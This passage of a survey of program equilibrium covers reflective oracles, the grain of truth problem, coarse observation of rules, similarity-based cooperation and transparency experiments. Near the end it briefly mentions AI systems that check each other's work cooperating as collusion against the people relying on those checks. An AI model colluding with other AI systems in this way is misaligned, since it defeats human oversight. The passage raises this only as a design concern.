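Sam Eisenstat showed that no one-to-one correspondence between X and [0,1]^X is continuous in both directions. If one were, then for each continuous map α from [0,1] to itself, exactly one rule r would answer every opponent t with α(t(t)), and r would change continuously with α. As in the proof of Lawvere's theorem, r(r) would be a fixed point of α. Choosing r(r) for each α would therefore give a fixed point that changes continuously with α.

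No such choice exists. Let α add a small number u to its input and cut the result off at 0 and 1. For u = 0.01 the only fixed point is 1, and for u = −0.01 it is 0. As u increases through 0, the chosen fixed point must jump from 0 to 1. A surjection avoids this problem because several members of X may behave the same way, so two almost identical responses can belong to members of X that are far apart.

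David Simmons proved that no metric space has a uniformly continuous evaluation that is even a surjection, meaning one that includes every uniformly continuous response. A metric space is a space in which any two points have a distance. A function on it is uniformly continuous if, for each precision we want in the output, a single precision of the input is enough everywhere. A player needs a uniformly continuous rule if they have to compute an answer to a given precision with the same fixed amount of work against every opponent.

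To see why, suppose that evaluation is uniformly continuous. Then for each k there is a distance δₖ such that every rule's answers to two opponents closer than δₖ differ by less than 2⁻ᵏ. If the space has pairs of distinct points that are arbitrarily close, we can choose opponents xₖ and yₖ closer than δₖ for each k so that some uniformly continuous response gives 0 against every yₖ and more than 2⁻ᵏ against every xₖ. Like the diagonal function, this response differs from every rule in the space, but it does so by requiring more precise information about the opponent, so the existence of fixed points does not help. If the space has no such pairs, every function on it is uniformly continuous and the original diagonal argument applies.

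Simmons also excluded locally compact Polish spaces, this time for ordinary continuity. A Polish space has a metric in which no limits are missing, and a countable set of points that come arbitrarily close to every other point. It is locally compact if every point has a compact neighbourhood, as in the line and the plane. Every locally compact Polish space has a metric in which closed, bounded regions are compact, and every continuous function on a compact region is uniformly continuous. The previous construction therefore works inside a bounded region. Polish spaces are a standard setting for computing with objects such as real numbers, so this result leaves less room for a solution that a machine could use.

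Another argument excludes every metric space that is a countable union of compact pieces, including the locally compact Polish spaces again and some others. It uses only the rules' responses to an infinite sequence of opponents that converges to a limit. The possible responses form an infinite-dimensional space, where compact sets are too thin for countably many of them to cover the space. A continuous map sends each compact piece of X to a compact set of responses, so together these sets always miss some response.

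### A claimed general answer

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims that no topological space solves the problem if [0,1]^X has a suitable topology. Lawvere's proof constructs a fixed point directly from the surjection, but Brouwer's theorem, which states that every continuous map from a ball to itself has a fixed point, has no such construction in general. McCallum therefore looks for a restricted mathematical universe that contains enough information about the surjection to construct fixed points, but also contains a continuous map from [0,1] to itself without a fixed point in that universe. These two properties contradict each other, so the surjection cannot exist.

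The step of the proof that produces a map without a fixed point appears to fail. Every computable continuous map α from [0,1] to itself has a computable fixed point, although some computable maps from a square to itself have none. If α leaves some rational number fixed, that number is a computable fixed point. Otherwise, a program can find out whether α(x) is above or below x at any rational x by calculating α(x) precisely enough, so it can approach a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval. McCallum's restricted universe satisfies axioms strong enough for this argument, so it cannot contain the map that the proof needs.

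*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) describes McCallum's work but does not reproduce the proofs, so it does not confirm the result. Garrabrant's question is best regarded as open until someone repairs the proof.

McCallum also claims a positive result if the same set of rules has two topologies. The topology on rules as players is finer (it has more open sets) than the one on rules as opponents, so two rules can be close as opponents without being close as players. The set in this construction consists of all strings of zeros and ones whose length is the first uncountable ordinal, and McCallum concedes that it may be too large for practical use. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* points out that this setting requires both a continuous surjection and a separate proof that the function giving each rule's answer to itself is continuous in the coarser topology.

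A different approach changes the logic. Bauer and Hanson (2024), in *The Countable Reals*, construct a mathematical universe, called a topos, in which one sequence lists all functions from the natural numbers to [0,1]. The natural numbers then take the place of X, and Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's. But two familiar principles fail in this universe: that every statement is either true or false, and that one can always make an infinite sequence of arbitrary choices.

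The construction starts from a sequence of real numbers discovered by Joseph Miller. Given an encoding of the sequence, a program can compute a number that is missing from it, but the number may depend on the encoding. If a program computes the same number from every encoding, that number is already in the sequence. Bauer and Hanson allow only computations whose result does not depend on the encoding, which blocks the diagonal argument. Their result doesn't answer Garrabrant's question, because that question concerns topological spaces in ordinary mathematics.

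### Copying and reversing

Suppose for now that a suitable space exists. The copying rule cooperates with each opponent with the same probability as the opponent cooperates with it. The reversing rule does the opposite: if the opponent cooperates with probability q, it cooperates with probability 1 − q. When the two meet, let p be the copying rule's answer and q the reversing rule's. Then

p = q and q = 1 − p,

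so both answers are 1/2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player then expects 1.5, the average over the four outcomes. With definite actions, as for "match" against "oppose", the two conditions have no solution. The proof-based FairBot avoids the contradiction in another way, because it doesn't always take the same action as its opponent.

Against the copying rule, a player who cooperates with probability p has an expected payoff of 1 + 2p − p, or 1 + p. This payoff is highest at p = 1, which the player can reach with the rule "always cooperate". Therefore, in every equilibrium that includes a copying rule, both players cooperate with certainty.

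The definition doesn't determine what two copying rules do against each other. It requires only that they cooperate with equal probability, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it. They are in equilibrium if they cooperate for certain, but if they defect, either player would gain by switching to "always cooperate". Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, whereas the outcome for two copying rules depends on the details of the space.

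A surjection alone may not provide a copying rule, which treats every opponent the way that opponent treats it. For any rule a, the function that takes t to t(a) is continuous, so the surjection gives some rule a′ that treats every opponent t the way t treats a. For a′ to be a copying rule, a′ and a must be the same.

Garrabrant therefore adds a condition. A continuous map f from X to Y is ubiquitous if, for every continuous map g from X to Y, there is a point x with f(x) = g(x). Let f take each rule to its behaviour, and let g take each rule a to the function that sends every rule t to t(a). If f is ubiquitous, it agrees with g at some rule a. That rule answers each t with t(a), so it is a copying rule. Using 1 − t(a) instead gives a reversing rule. Every ubiquitous map is also a surjection, because g can be constant. Garrabrant notes that a weaker condition may be enough for the copying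 rule.

### What a reflective oracle answers

A similar set of rules does exist if we replace continuity with computation. It relies on reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that machines can consult, and it may answer questions that no machine could answer alone. The machines here can also toss coins, so on a given input each has some probability of outputting c, some of outputting d, and perhaps some of never answering.

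A question to the oracle names a machine M, an input x and a rational number p, and asks whether M outputs c on input x with probability greater than p. M may itself consult the same oracle. The oracle has to follow these rules:

- It answers "yes" if M outputs c with probability greater than p.
- It answers "no" if M outputs d with probability greater than 1 − p.
- In all other cases, it may answer at random, with any probabilities.

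If M always outputs c or d, the oracle has this freedom only when the probability of c is exactly p. If M may run forever, the oracle has more freedom, and its answers in effect determine how the missing probability is divided between c and d.

A reflective oracle must be free to answer at random when the probability it is asked about equals the threshold. Consider a machine that uses its own text to ask the oracle whether it outputs c with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs d if the answer is "yes" and c if it is "no". An oracle that always said "yes" would be wrong, because the machine would then always output d. Always saying "no" would also be wrong, because the machine would then always output c. But if the oracle gives each answer with probability 1/2, the machine outputs c with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues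 (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that a reflective oracle can answer this machine in no other way. If the machine asks about a threshold of 0.7 instead, the oracle must say "yes" with probability 0.3.

Because a reflective oracle's answers are random at the threshold, a machine can approximate another machine's probabilities but cannot always determine them exactly. The diagonal response "cooperate for certain if p is at most one half, and otherwise defect for certain" requires an exact comparison. A machine with a reflective oracle can follow this rule when p is not one half. When p is one half, it may cooperate with any probability, which fills the gap between certain cooperation and certain defection and creates a fixed point.

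Shizuo Kakutani's generalisation of Brouwer's theorem implies that a reflective oracle exists. There are countably many questions, so an oracle is a list of probabilities, one for each question. If the machines use a given list to answer their questions, that list determines how likely each machine is to output c or d, and hence which answers would be correct. For each question, the correct answer is a definite "yes", a definite "no" or any probability between them, so the correct lists form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also correct. A small enough change in the original list cannot make a definite answer optional, because a run that halts uses only finitely many answers from the list. Under these conditions, the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some list is among its own correct lists, and that list is a reflective oracle.

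Economists use the same theorem to prove that Nash equilibria exist, and the two proofs are closely related. The oracle randomises only when neither answer is required, just as a player in equilibrium randomises only between equally good actions.

### Rules that can evaluate each other

Eisenstat used reflective oracles to give a computational answer to the converse Lawvere problem. The rules are the texts of all machines with access to a fixed reflective oracle. Eisenstat's procedure finds an action by querying the oracle, because some of these machines run forever on some inputs, so evaluating them by running them would give only a partial function.

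To evaluate M on input x, the procedure starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Ask whether M outputs c with probability greater than the midpoint of the interval.
2. Toss a fair coin. If it shows heads, stop and output c if the answer was "yes" and d if it was "no".
3. If it shows tails, continue with the upper half of the interval after "yes" and the lower half after "no".

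Suppose that M outputs c with probability 0.7 and d otherwise. The answer at 1/2 is "yes", so the procedure outputs c at once with probability 1/2. The answer at 3/4 is "no", which adds 1/4 to the probability of d. The next two answers, at 5/8 and 11/16, are both "yes" and add 1/8 and 1/16 to the probability of c, bringing it to 0.6875. Continuing in this way brings the probability of c to exactly 0.7. The procedure asks two questions on average and stops with probability 1. Even if M may run forever, the procedure ends with an action, and it outputs c and d each at least as often as M does.

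Every machine therefore becomes a rule that always answers. The set includes a rule for every response that an oracle machine can compute, and another oracle machine can evaluate any rule against any other. When rules had to give definite actions, we could have a complete set or computable evaluation, but not both unless some programs gave no answer. Allowing probabilities makes both possible, although evaluation produces an action with the right probability without revealing that probability.

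By Kleene's recursion theorem, the set also satisfies the computational version of Garrabrant's ubiquity condition, so it contains copying and reversing rules. When two copying rules play each other, any shared probability is consistent, so their behavior depends on the oracle. One can also use this set to derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's, but the derivation is circular because the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem.

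The oracle changes the earlier result about matching pennies. Suppose player 1 asks the oracle whether player 2 shows heads with probability greater than 1/2, and shows heads after "yes" and tails after "no". Player 2 asks the same question about player 1 and does the opposite. If either player favored one side, the oracle would give definite answers that contradict each other, so both must show heads with probability 1/2. Each then plays a best reply to the other's probabilities, though not to the side the other's coin actually shows. No machine could do this against every opponent without the oracle.

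Players who reason in this way still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best reply whatever the probability that the other player cooperates. Seeing the other player's rule helps them only if they choose a rule, such as the copying rule, that makes the opponent's payoff depend on how the opponent treats them.

### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other during an infinitely repeated game. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and chooses a best reply given those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer showed that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

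This condition is hard to satisfy because each player's strategy is a best reply to beliefs about the other players' strategies. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains best replies to beliefs about strategies in that class.

Wyeth and colleagues describe a class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from Kalai and Lehrer. Each strategy cooperates either until some round t or forever, but once either player defects, it defects in every later round. A player who expects the opponent to defect first in a particular round may want to defect one round earlier, and the class contains a strategy that does so. So whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, the class contains a best reply. But it contains very few of the strategies that people or programs might use, and none that cooperate again after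 a defection.

Larger classes of strategies cause problems. The class of all strategies is uncountable, so no belief can give every strategy positive probability. The computable strategies are countable, but Nachbar and Zame showed that some of them have no computable best reply.

The solution is the class of all strategies that machines with a reflective oracle can carry out. This class includes every computable strategy, and it is countable because there are only countably many such machines. A player can therefore give every strategy in the class positive probability, and an oracle machine can combine their predictions into one.

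The class also contains best replies to such beliefs. To compare two actions, a player can construct a machine that outputs c with probability above 1/2 exactly when the first action has the higher expected payoff, then ask the oracle about that machine. If the two payoffs are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is a best reply.

Wyeth and colleagues apply this class to known and unknown games. If the players know which repeated game they are playing and have suitable beliefs over the class, they approach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. Their play can approach an equilibrium in mixed actions even though nothing requires them to randomise.

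Players who don't know the game may never discover that their beliefs are wrong if they always choose the action that looks best. The proof therefore uses Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a time as if it were true. If all players do this in a computable game, with any number of players, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 for any ε above 0.

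Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein presented the first version of this solution in 2016. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper focused on unknown games and did not correctly formulate or prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

All the players must consult the same oracle. When several equilibria are possible, the oracle's answers help determine which one the players expect, so the solution assumes part of the coordination that one might expect a theory of learning to explain.

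### How computable the solution is

No ordinary program can replace a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to any desired precision, the probability that the oracle answers "yes" to a given question. We could then build a machine that, without consulting the oracle, calculates this probability for the question "Does this machine output c with probability greater than 1/2?" The machine outputs c as soon as it finds that the probability is below 2/3, or d as soon as it finds that it is above 1/3. At least one of these is true, so the machine always halts. If it outputs c, the oracle must answer "yes" with probability 1, which contradicts the finding that the probability is below 2/3. If it outputs d, the oracle must answer "yes" with probability 0, which contradicts the finding that the probability is above 1/3.

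However, a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, and Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies in their solution can be limit-computable too. A function is limit-computable if a program can produce an endless sequence of guesses that approaches the right value, though in general we cannot tell when the guesses have become as accurate as we want.

The halting problem is limit-computable in this sense. A program can run a given machine, guessing "it never halts" at first and switching to "it halts" if the machine stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while the machine is running, there is no general way to tell whether the current guess is final. Actual players could therefore approximate the strategies in the solution, but they could not in general know how close their current approximation was.

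## Keeping every rule and limiting what is observed

Every consistent set of rules described so far leaves out some ways of responding to the opponent. Wärneryd instead allows every response to what a player sees, but each player sees only which class the opponent's rule belongs to.

A rule assigns an action to each class, so m classes and a finite set A of actions give |A|ᵐ rules. If A contains at least two actions, there are more rules than classes, so at least one class contains several rules that the opponent can't tell apart. The diagonal function always treats at least two rules in the same class differently, so a player who sees only classes can't follow it.

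### The Prisoner's Dilemma with two classes

With two classes, we can write each rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma as two letters, the first for its action against class 1 and the second for its action against class 2. In Wärneryd's first example, class 1 contains only the rule cd, and class 2 contains the other three:

| | cd (class 1) | cc (class 2) | dc (class 2) | dd (class 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
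| **cd (class 1)** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **cc (class 2)** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **dc (class 2)** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **dd (class 2)** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

When cd meets cc, for instance, cd responds to class 2 and defects, while cc responds to class 1 and cooperates. Two players using cd get 2 each, and a player who switches to any other rule gets at most 1, so this is an equilibrium. The only other equilibrium in pure strategies has both players using dd. Wärneryd concludes that Gauthier's account of conditional cooperation is logically sound if "straightforward maximizer" refers to everyone in class 2 rather than to a single rule that always defects.

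In the second example, cd shares class 1 with the unconditional cooperator cc:

| | cc (class 1) | cd (class 1) | dc (class 2) | dd (class 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cc (class 1)** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **cd (class 1)** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **dc (class 2)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **dd (class 2)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two players with cd are again in equilibrium, although neither can tell whether the other has cd or cc. Both rules cooperate with members of class 1, so a conditional cooperator doesn't have to recognise exact copies. The equilibrium is less secure than in the first example, because a player who switches from cd to cc still gets 2, and the other player can then get 3 by defecting.

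Some ways of sorting the rules make cooperation impossible. Suppose class 1 contains cd and dc, and class 2 contains cc and dd. Two players with cd cooperate, but one of them can switch to dc without leaving class 1. The opponent still cooperates, and the player who switched defects and gets 3.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever they have submitted and whatever they observe, they could switch to a submission that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action they like. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. Testing a program from the outside can allow such deviations, because if the opponent sees only how the program behaves on certain test inputs, its owner can change what it does on all the others.

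### Lotteries and punishments

Classes also let the players choose an outcome at random together. Wärneryd uses a version of the Battle of the Sexes in which the players want to take different actions:

| | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **a₂** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium of this base game, each player chooses a₁ with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of 2/3. Now suppose that each player has three classes of rules. Classes 1 and 2 contain one rule each, and class 3 contains the player's other six rules. The four rules in the small classes are:

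| Rule | Against class 1 | Against class 2 | Against class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, class 1 | a₁ | a₂ | a₂ |
| Player 1, class 2 | a₂ | a₁ | a₂ |
| Player 2, class 1 | a₂ | a₁ | a₂ |
| Player 2, class 2 | a₁ | a₂ | a₂ |

If the players' class numbers are equal, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If one player has class 1 and the other class 2, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. Each player picks class 1 or class 2 with equal probability, so neither can change the odds by favoring one class, and each gets 1.5 on average. A player who uses a rule from class 3 faces a₂ and gets at most 1. Kalai and colleagues' devices run their lotteries similarly, by adding two random numbers.

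An opponent punishes a deviator more harshly by playing a₂ with probability 2/3 than by playing it for certain, because the mixture holds the deviator to the minmax payoff of 2/3. A single rule can't do this, because it gives one definite action for each class, so Wärneryd spreads the punishment over several rules. In his next example, three of each player's sixteen rules each have a class to themselves, and the other thirteen share a fourth class. Against the fourth class, two of the three rules play a₂ and one plays a₁, so a player who draws one of the three at random plays a₂ with probability 2/3. When both players draw this way, they receive 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, and 2 and 1 with probability 1/3, which gives player 1 an expected payoff of 4/3 and player 2 an expected payoff of 5/3.

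The general proof uses a larger table of the same kind. To approximate a lottery over outcomes, we write its probabilities as multiples of 1/m, where m is a whole number. We fill the first row of an m-by-m table with outcomes in these proportions, and form each later row by shifting the previous row by one place. Every row and column then contains the outcomes in the same proportions. Each player draws one of m rules with equal probability, and the table gives the outcome for each pair of rules. All other rules form one further class, and a player who uses any of them faces the punishment.

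As m grows, the equilibrium payoffs come as close as we like to any target that a lottery over outcomes can produce, provided the target gives each player more than the minmax payoff. Wärneryd also shows that a single game can approximate every target on a finite list. In the 2009 draft, Wärneryd argues that the approximation makes no practical difference, because no real randomising device can produce irrational probabilities.

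The theorem doesn't explain where the classes come from. Wärneryd designs them in the proof to fit the target payoffs, and Peters and Szentes object to this kind of design in other sets of contracts. Wärneryd also puts each rule used in equilibrium in its own class. He concedes that this hardly seems in the spirit of coarse observation, but says extra classes of unused rules could make the observation coarser.

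### Signals about both players' rules

In Wärneryd's games, what a player learns depends only on the opponent's rule. In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999), signals can depend on both players' rules, so they can show whether the two rules are the same. Classes can't always show this, because when two rules share a class, a player using one of them can't tell whether the opponent uses the same rule or the other.

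The set of rules still exists, because the list of signals is fixed in advance. With two signals, "same" and "different", and two actions, there are four rules. One is to cooperate after "same" and defect after "different", and it is an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma for both players to use this rule.

Levine and Pesendorfer study which strategies survive in a population over time, assuming that players imitate existing strategies more often than they introduce new ones. In the 2007 version, *The evolution of cooperation through imitation*, the long-run outcome is efficient if players recognise their opponents' behaviour perfectly. If recognition is imperfect, the outcome is not efficient, but it gets closer to efficiency as the information becomes more accurate. Players then act as if they felt altruistic towards opponents who seem similar to them and spiteful towards those who seem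 different.

Suppose each signal is wrong with probability e. If both players use the conditional rule, each cooperates with probability 1 − e and has an expected payoff of 2 − e. A player who switches to always defecting is mistaken for a copy with probability e, and so has an expected payoff of 1 + 2e. Switching gains nothing as long as e is at most 1/3.

Even weaker signals can help when the players meet repeatedly. *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2015) studies repeated games with private monitoring, in which each player has their own, possibly misleading, evidence of what the others have done. Block and Levine prove that a result resembling a folk theorem holds even if the players have only a small chance of understanding an opponent's intentions. Block considers cases in which only some players receive informative signals. If the players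 can send public messages, then in equilibrium they truthfully share what they know, and a folk theorem holds.

### Rules that respond to a similarity score

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each rule is a function from a single number, which measures how different the two players' rules are, to a mixed action. Every such function can be allowed as a rule, because the number is always a real number, whatever the rules are.

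In the simplest example, the players choose thresholds θ₁ and θ₂, and each cooperates if the score they receive is at most their own threshold. Each player's score is |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z, where Z is random noise drawn separately for each player from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are ½ and ¾, each score is ¼ + Z, so the first player cooperates with probability ¼ and the second with probability ½.

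If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose that player 1 lowers their threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most ½. The lower threshold makes player 1 defect more often, but it also raises both scores by x. Player 1 now cooperates with probability 1 − 2x and player 2 with probability 1 − x. With the payoffs used here for the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 expects

1 + 2(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2,

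exactly as before. Lowering the threshold further reduces this payoff, and so does raising it above 1, so both players choosing 1 is an equilibrium. If mutual cooperation were worth more than 2, and a lone defector still got 1 more than that, any change of threshold would make player 1 worse off.

Any other equal thresholds between 0 and 1 also form an equilibrium in which the two players cooperate some of the time. If both thresholds are 0 or less, the players always defect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for the same payoffs and any single-peaked noise distribution that gives some probability to every interval, two thresholds are in equilibrium exactly when they are equal and no higher than the peak. Normally distributed noise therefore limits each player to cooperating at most half the time.

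Other outcomes become possible if we can choose how to measure the difference. For any pair of independent mixed actions that gives each player at least the minmax payoff, some measure supports that pair in equilibrium. The measure can simply equal 0 if both players submit the expected rules and 1 otherwise. Each rule then plays its owner's mixed action from the pair after 0 and punishes the other player after 1. This works like programs that compare each other's texts, except that the measure makes the comparison.

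Like text comparison, such a measure can support very unequal outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, player 1 can always cooperate while player 2 cooperates with probability 2/3, giving expected payoffs of 4/3 to player 1 and 7/3 to player 2. But the measure used to support this outcome treats two copies of player 1's rule as different, so it is hardly a natural measure of similarity.

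Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also consider measures that satisfy three conditions:

- Both players are treated symmetrically.
- No rule gets a lower score against another rule than against its own copy.
- High scores reveal little, so a player can take any mixed action and still appear about as different from the opponent as possible.

In some symmetric games, each player's payoff is the sum of one term that depends on their own action and another that depends on the other player's action. If the players use threshold rules in such a game, they get equal payoffs in every equilibrium unless another equilibrium is better for both of them. The main idea of the proof is that a player who gets less than the other can often gain by copying the other's rule. The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here are sums of this kind.

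Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. Instead of choosing c or d, each network produced a function with ten inputs and three outputs. The closer this function was to a fixed cooperative one, the more the network cooperated. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of −1, and mutual defection gave −5. The two networks took turns adjusting to improve their payoffs against each other.

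Randomly initialised networks generally ended up defecting, and in all 26 runs at least one player got less than −5. Cooperating with similar opponents benefits a player only if the opponent already does the same. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against random networks. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training but unlearned some of that cooperation in the second.

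### Programs with beliefs about their opponents

Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent, in the form of probabilities over a finite set of programs, instead of the opponent's text. A transparency map sets the belief a program receives for each program the opponent might submit. If the belief always gives probability 1 to the opponent's actual program, this is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same for every opponent, the players in effect choose actions in the base game. Unlike Wärneryd, they restrict the rules as well as the information, because players choose from a short list of programs.

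Their experiments use eight programs: "always cooperate", "always defect", DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that run the opponent on fixed test programs. One of the four, TitForTatBot, copies what its opponent does against "always cooperate". If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1.

Each program works out what it would do against every opponent it considers possible. It then cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call the program's caution.

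The belief gives more probability to programs that resemble the actual opponent. One version of the experiment measures resemblance by behaviour, counting the opponents against which two programs act differently. The other measures it by code structure, counting the edits needed to turn one program into the other, relative to the size of the larger program.

We measure both versions on the same scale, a transparency level t between 0 and 1. Before any information arrives, the eight programs are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. If we draw one program at random from the belief, t is the fraction of these 3 bits that the draw removes on average.

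Duclaux and colleagues raised t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 for nine levels of caution and computed all the equilibria in each case. They also simulated how populations of programs evolve under replicator dynamics, in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common.

With full transparency, the probability of mutual cooperation is 1, 11/18 or 0, depending on the equilibrium. All 1,000 simulated populations, with starting shares drawn at random, reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one of them, and in 955 it survived alongside "always cooperate" and TitForTatBot.

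With less transparency, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium only above a threshold, which rises with caution:

| Caution α | Threshold for t, by behaviour | Threshold for t, by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

DupocBot illustrates why there is a threshold. Of the eight programs, it cooperates with "always cooperate", TitForTatBot and its own copy. Without information, it assigns these three a total probability of 3/8, so it defects at every level of caution in the table. As transparency increases, a DupocBot facing its copy assigns more probability to that copy and similar programs. The two copies start to cooperate once the total probability of the three programs reaches α.

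At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, with a few exceptions in the version based on behaviour. At α = 0.9 and t between 0.34 and 0.37, for example, populations cycled among four programs. In the three ranges where this happened, the long-run probability of mutual cooperation was about 0.2.

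These results assume that proofs that a search has failed don't fit within the programs' length limits. If they do fit, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but some cooperative equilibria also appear at low transparency, so there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency generally increases cooperation.

The transparency level also understates how much information the programs receive, because it describes a single random draw from the belief, while a program receives the whole belief. The eight programs all differ in behavior and code, so each produces a different belief whenever t is above 0. A program could identify its opponent exactly by looking up the belief in a stored list. The experiments therefore measure how well programs cooperate when they use their information in one particular way.

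Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems meant to check each other's work. Mutual cooperation between such systems could be collusion against the people who rely on the checks, so a designer might want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### Can people read each other's rules?

Anyone can check a program's text, but people have to judge each other's intentions by outward signs. The economist Robert Frank argued in the late 1980s that such signs can be reliable. In Wärneryd's summary of the argument, evolution would have favoured physical characteristics that reveal a person's disposition. The evidence includes the psychologist Paul Ekman's finding that people struggle to lie without giving themselves away through facial expressions they can't consciously control.

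In a 2009 draft, Wärneryd doubts that evolution would produce reliable signs of this kind, even for broad classes of decision rules. His games require players to observe something about the rules themselves. If people described their own rules, they would have an incentive to lie. Physical signs have a similar problem, which biologists illustrate with a green beard. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, a defector with a green beard would do better than any of them. Such defectors would spread, and the beard would no longer indicate cooperation.

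Oesterheld and colleagues describe a model with the same problem. Each player chooses one of 100 tags and a rule for responding to the opponent's tag. Because the tag doesn't depend on the rule, a player can keep the tag and start defecting without the opponent noticing. Both players therefore always defect in every equilibrium.

Yet simulated populations with tags sometimes maintain some cooperation. By chance, individuals with one tag cooperate more with each other and become more common. Defectors with the same tag then take over, but by then another cooperative tag may have appeared.

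Frank's argument therefore depends on signs that defectors can't easily copy. Ekman's finding is relevant because involuntary expressions are hard to fake, but an expression that reveals a lie doesn't necessarily show how the person would treat a cooperator. The signs don't have to be perfect. In Wärneryd's second example, one fact about the opponent is enough, and in the calculation with noisy signals, cooperation is stable even if a third of the signals are wrong. But the error rate can evolve, because defectors gain from looking more like cooperators and cooperators gain from spotting the difference. The reliability of the signs depends on which ability improves faster.

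## Programs written and played: simulations, tournaments and language models

The theory of program equilibrium leaves open which programs people would submit without knowing which programs they will face. Philosophers, hobbyists and, more recently, language models have written programs for such games, and the results depend heavily on which programs take part.

### Danielson's moral players

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson used simulations to argue that morality can be rational. He built "moral" players that did better than amoral ones in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994), the players were programs in Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of logical rules. They met only once, each could recognise the other's strategy, and successful strategies spread as in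 evolution.

Gauthier's constrained maximizer appears here as the conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who cooperates with it. Danielson saw no reason to cooperate with partners who would cooperate anyway. His reciprocal cooperator therefore cooperates only with partners whose cooperation depends on its own, and exploits the rest, much as PrudentBot does. Philipps uses the same payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma as the earlier sections, which gives the row player these payoffs:

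| | Unconditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Danielson defended the reciprocal cooperator with an evolutionary argument, which we can check with the table. Suppose a population consists of unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators and straightforward maximizers, with shares u, k and m. A conditional cooperator earns 2u + 2k + m on average and a straightforward maximizer earns 3u + k + m, so the maximizers do better whenever u is larger than k. Because the conditional cooperators tolerate the unconditional ones, the maximizers continue to have unconditional cooperators to exploit. If reciprocal cooperators with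 share r replace the conditional ones, they earn 3u + 2r + m and the maximizers earn 3u + r + m, so the reciprocal cooperators do better whatever the other shares are.

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a moral monster. Philipps illustrates the problem with a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. By the same reasoning, one should get rid of weak people to deprive those who prey on them. Philipps concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality fails here, though he takes the simulations seriously because people do argue this way about law and politics.

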